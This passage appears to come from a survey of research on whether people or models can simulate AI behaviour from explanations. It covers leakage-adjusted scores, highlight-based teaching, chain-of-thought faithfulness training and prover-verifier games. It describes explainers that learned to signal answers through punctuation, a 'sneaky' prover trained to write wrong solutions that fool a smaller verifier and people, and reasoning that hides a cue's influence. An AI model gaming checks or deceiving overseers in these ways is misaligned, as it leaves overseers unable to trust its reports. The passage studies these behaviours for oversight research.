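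They trained T5, a language model, to do both tasks and explain its answers, and trained another T5 model as the simulator. On the common-sense questions, the simulator was 92.3% accurate with explanations generated by one method, compared with 90.1% for explanations and answers by people. The adjusted scores reverse that order, at −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people. The best method, which wrote an explanation for each possible answer before choosing an answer, scored 10.3.

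Pruthi and colleagues object that the adjustment fails when most explanations leak. If 99 of 100 explanations leak, the remaining one determines half the score, and if all of them leak, the score is undefined.

Hase and colleagues also used the simulator during training. The model's explanations earned a reward that rises with the first term below and falls with the second:

$$\alpha \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - (1-\alpha) \log p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e})$$

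Here p is the probability the simulator gives to the model's answer ŷ, x is the question, ê is the explanation, and α sets the balance. An explanation that only states the answer raises both terms, so its score stays low. Choosing words one at a time gives no useful gradient, as with path length, so the program used two approximate methods.

The more stable method reduced leakage modestly, from 86% to 75% for one type of model on the common-sense questions. Only one of the four adjusted scores showed a statistically significant improvement, from −15.8 to −10.1. It was still negative, so those explanations still misled the simulator on average. Task accuracy did not change significantly.

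### Explanations as teaching material

A simpler way to prevent leakage is to show the student explanations only while it learns. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to a university applicant who studies past admission decisions and the committee's comments, then predicts a new decision without comments. A comment that only repeats the decision doesn't help, because the applicant already knows the past decisions.

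In their first test, the teachers were people who had judged film reviews and highlighted the passages that supported their verdicts. The student was BERT, another language model. Training penalized it when its attention, the weight it gives to each word, strayed from the highlighted passages. The table shows how often it matched the human verdict on unseen reviews:

| Reviews in training | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
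|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% | 6.0 points |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 2.9 points |

The student trained on 600 reviews matched the verdicts on 755 of 1,000 new reviews without the highlights and 815 with them. Without highlights, it needed 1,200 training reviews to do about as well, so the highlights helped about as much as 600 extra reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues then used the measure to compare seven methods for highlighting the words that matter to a classifier. Most pairs of methods shared less than a third of their highlighted words. A student trained on 1,000 reviews without explanations matched the classifier on 91.5% of new reviews. Highlights based on the classifier's attention raised this to 93.9%. Highlights from LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, made little difference, at 91.3%.

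Another method, a deliberate cheat, highlighted the opening words of positive reviews and the words just after them in negative ones. A student that saw the highlights during the test could classify every review correctly, but here the student didn't see them, and the cheat lowered its accuracy to 82.8%.

In *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), the explanations themselves improve through training. The teacher is a transformer, which computes attention in many separate units called heads, and the explainer mixes the heads' outputs into one set of highlights. Each training step goes as follows:

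1. The student adjusts its weights to match the teacher's outputs and highlights.
2. The program calculates how a slightly different mix of heads would have changed what the student learned, and so how well the student would predict the teacher without highlights.
3. The program shifts the mix in the direction that helps the student most.

The mix of heads changes smoothly, so it needs no separate estimator. Sparsemax, which regional tree regularization also uses, gives most heads a weight of zero. This kind of training doesn't change the teacher, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same, but it also can't make a complicated model simpler.

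When trained on 500 film reviews, the student matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews, compared with 81.7% without explanations and 84.8% with the best of five fixed explanation methods. The gain was much smaller on images. With 2,250 training images, agreement rose from 81.2% to 83.1%, and the best fixed method reached 82.5%. Fernandes and colleagues report that some earlier explainers, trained directly for simulation accuracy, had learned to signal the answer by highlighting only punctuation or common words.

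### Predicting answers to changed questions

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, and a reader may use one explanation to guess how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, test whether such guesses are right. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Guessing answers this way is a form of the counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe.

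For each explanation, a language model writes several related questions, and a reader decides what answer the explanation implies for each. Questions to which it implies no answer drop out, leaving a set C*. The precision of the explanation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

where h(x′) is the answer the reader infers and o is the one the model gives. An explanation can have high precision because it implies very little, so Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is higher when the remaining questions differ more from one another. Stating the answer to the original question no longer guarantees success, because the reader has to predict other answers.

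On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models are long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. In one failure, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries seldom eat pork, but when asked about pork belly, it answered no.

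People's approval of an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision (correlation 0.012), while different raters' approval scores correlated at 0.388 with each other. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make its behaviour predictable.

### Training language models to be predictable

More recent work rewards predictability directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply it to chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Their main experiments use questions with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. Training works as follows:

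1. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
2. A simulator, which is another language model, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the model's answer without it. It also makes a prediction from the model's original answer alone.
3. If the reasoning led the simulator to the wrong prediction, the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
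4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. It weights examples by whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator compared with the answer alone.

The program repeats these steps for up to six rounds. It penalizes the model only for writing reasoning that hides the professor's influence or falsely claims it, not for following the professor.

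The training cues changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave to a set of general-knowledge questions. A simulator that always predicts "no change" would be right 65% of the time, so Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of the simulator's accuracy on changed answers and its accuracy on unchanged ones, instead of overall accuracy. Always predicting "no change" then scores 0. Training raised this score by about 35 points.

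The gain was only 2 points on more general variations, such as asking for the least instead of the most. For these, the program kept only questions that the simulator and the model answered differently, so the simulator had to rely on the model's reasoning instead of its own knowledge. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one. Because the rewriting step tells the model to state the cue's influence, the model may have learned mostly to report one kind of influence, which would explain why other predictions improved so little.

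Others train the explanation separately from the reasoning. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to reward an explanation by how well a simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour. It gives the example of a model that claims to refuse a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the claim is true, an auditor knows which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

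Any such training can change the behaviour that the explanations describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to state how their answers would change without a hint. If a model learned to report that it answers A with the hint and B without it, but after training it answered B in both cases, its report would be false. The paper finds that the explanations follow the model's new behaviour even though the training examples describe the old one.

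*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. It used five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, and compared their predictions with and without explanations from two Qwen models. Before the Qwen models were trained, their explanations did not help. After training, the explanations helped the weak simulators but hurt the strong ones, because the Qwen models had learned to make confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A researcher who used only a weak simulator would have concluded that the training worked.

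### Solutions that a smaller model can check

Checking an answer is a different task from predicting it. A reader may confirm every line of a calculation and still not know whether the model will get the next one right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) train a model to write answers that are easy to check. Unlike most researchers who use models as stand-ins for human readers, they also measure the effect on people.

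At OpenAI, they used two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
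2. The prover learns in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

The sneaky role gives the verifier mistakes that are harder and harder to catch, so the prover can't keep relying on the same trick. The method needs problems with known answers because both stages depend on knowing which solutions are correct.

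Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When it trained with the verifier, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the trained prover's solutions as well as the untrained prover's, and the trained prover solved substantially more problems.

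It still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It resembles the drop in AUC under a strong tree penalty, but here the reader checks the model's actual output instead of a tree that approximates the model.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were still hard to follow. A verifier that is too capable apparently puts little pressure on the prover to write clearly.

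### Whether students and people agree

The contractors' results are the best evidence here that a model can replace people during training, because people became better at the task after the prover trained against a model, but they cover only grade-school mathematics. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. This suggests that what fools the small model also fools people, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a flawed pilot study.

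Models and people also agree fairly well about what a short text implies. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes/no questions, agreement was 0.50 between two people, 0.49 between a person and GPT-4, and 0.34 between a person and GPT-3. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute as another person, although people did not agree closely with each other.

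Model and human simulators agree less on whether an explanation helps. Three of the researchers behind the leakage adjustment acted as simulators on 600 examples. In 78% of cases, they agreed with the T5 simulator on whether an explanation leaked the answer. But of the 159 explanations that helped T5 make the right prediction, only 50 helped the researchers do so, and of the 85 that misled T5, only 23 misled the researchers. Hase and colleagues also found that models were better at predicting models and people at predicting people, by about 13 percentage points on average. A student model may therefore succeed because it makes the same mistakes as its teacher, which would not help a human reader.

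Pruthi and colleagues repeated their film-review test with 30 online workers in three groups. Each worker studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 without them. Workers who had seen random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. Student models had put attention well ahead of both random highlights and LIME. None of the differences between the groups of workers was statistically significant, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the student models' ranking.

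A larger test could settle the matter. The highlights raised BERT's score from 75.5% to 81.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, each group would need to give about 730 answers, compared with the 200 that each group of workers gave. At 20 answers per person, that would take about 37 people per group, and more after accounting for differences between people.

A test of whether a model can stand in for human readers should also give both the same questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this, and instructs the human participants to predict the explained model's answer instead of giving their own. Like *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), it measures predictions with and without the explanation, so that an explanation doesn't look useful just because the reader could already guess the answer.

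People should take the test again after training, even if they agreed with the student beforehand, because training reinforces whatever raises the student's score, including habits that only the student responds to, such as punctuation used as a code. If the student's accuracy goes up and people's does not, the student is no longer a good substitute. People would still answer far fewer questions than the student, which makes about 1,000 or more predictions per training round in the experiments by Hase and Potts.

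Student accuracy also doesn't measure the time a person needs. A program can follow a mimic tree with 25 tests as reliably as one with three, so both trees would score as perfectly simulatable if the student just carried out the tests. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a teacher could in principle give all its weights as the explanation, and a student could copy them. They avoid this by allowing only short highlights and by using students built differently from the teacher. Lage and colleagues chose among trees, and a student used for that task would need limits that make it slow down or fail where people do. Those points can only be found by timing people.
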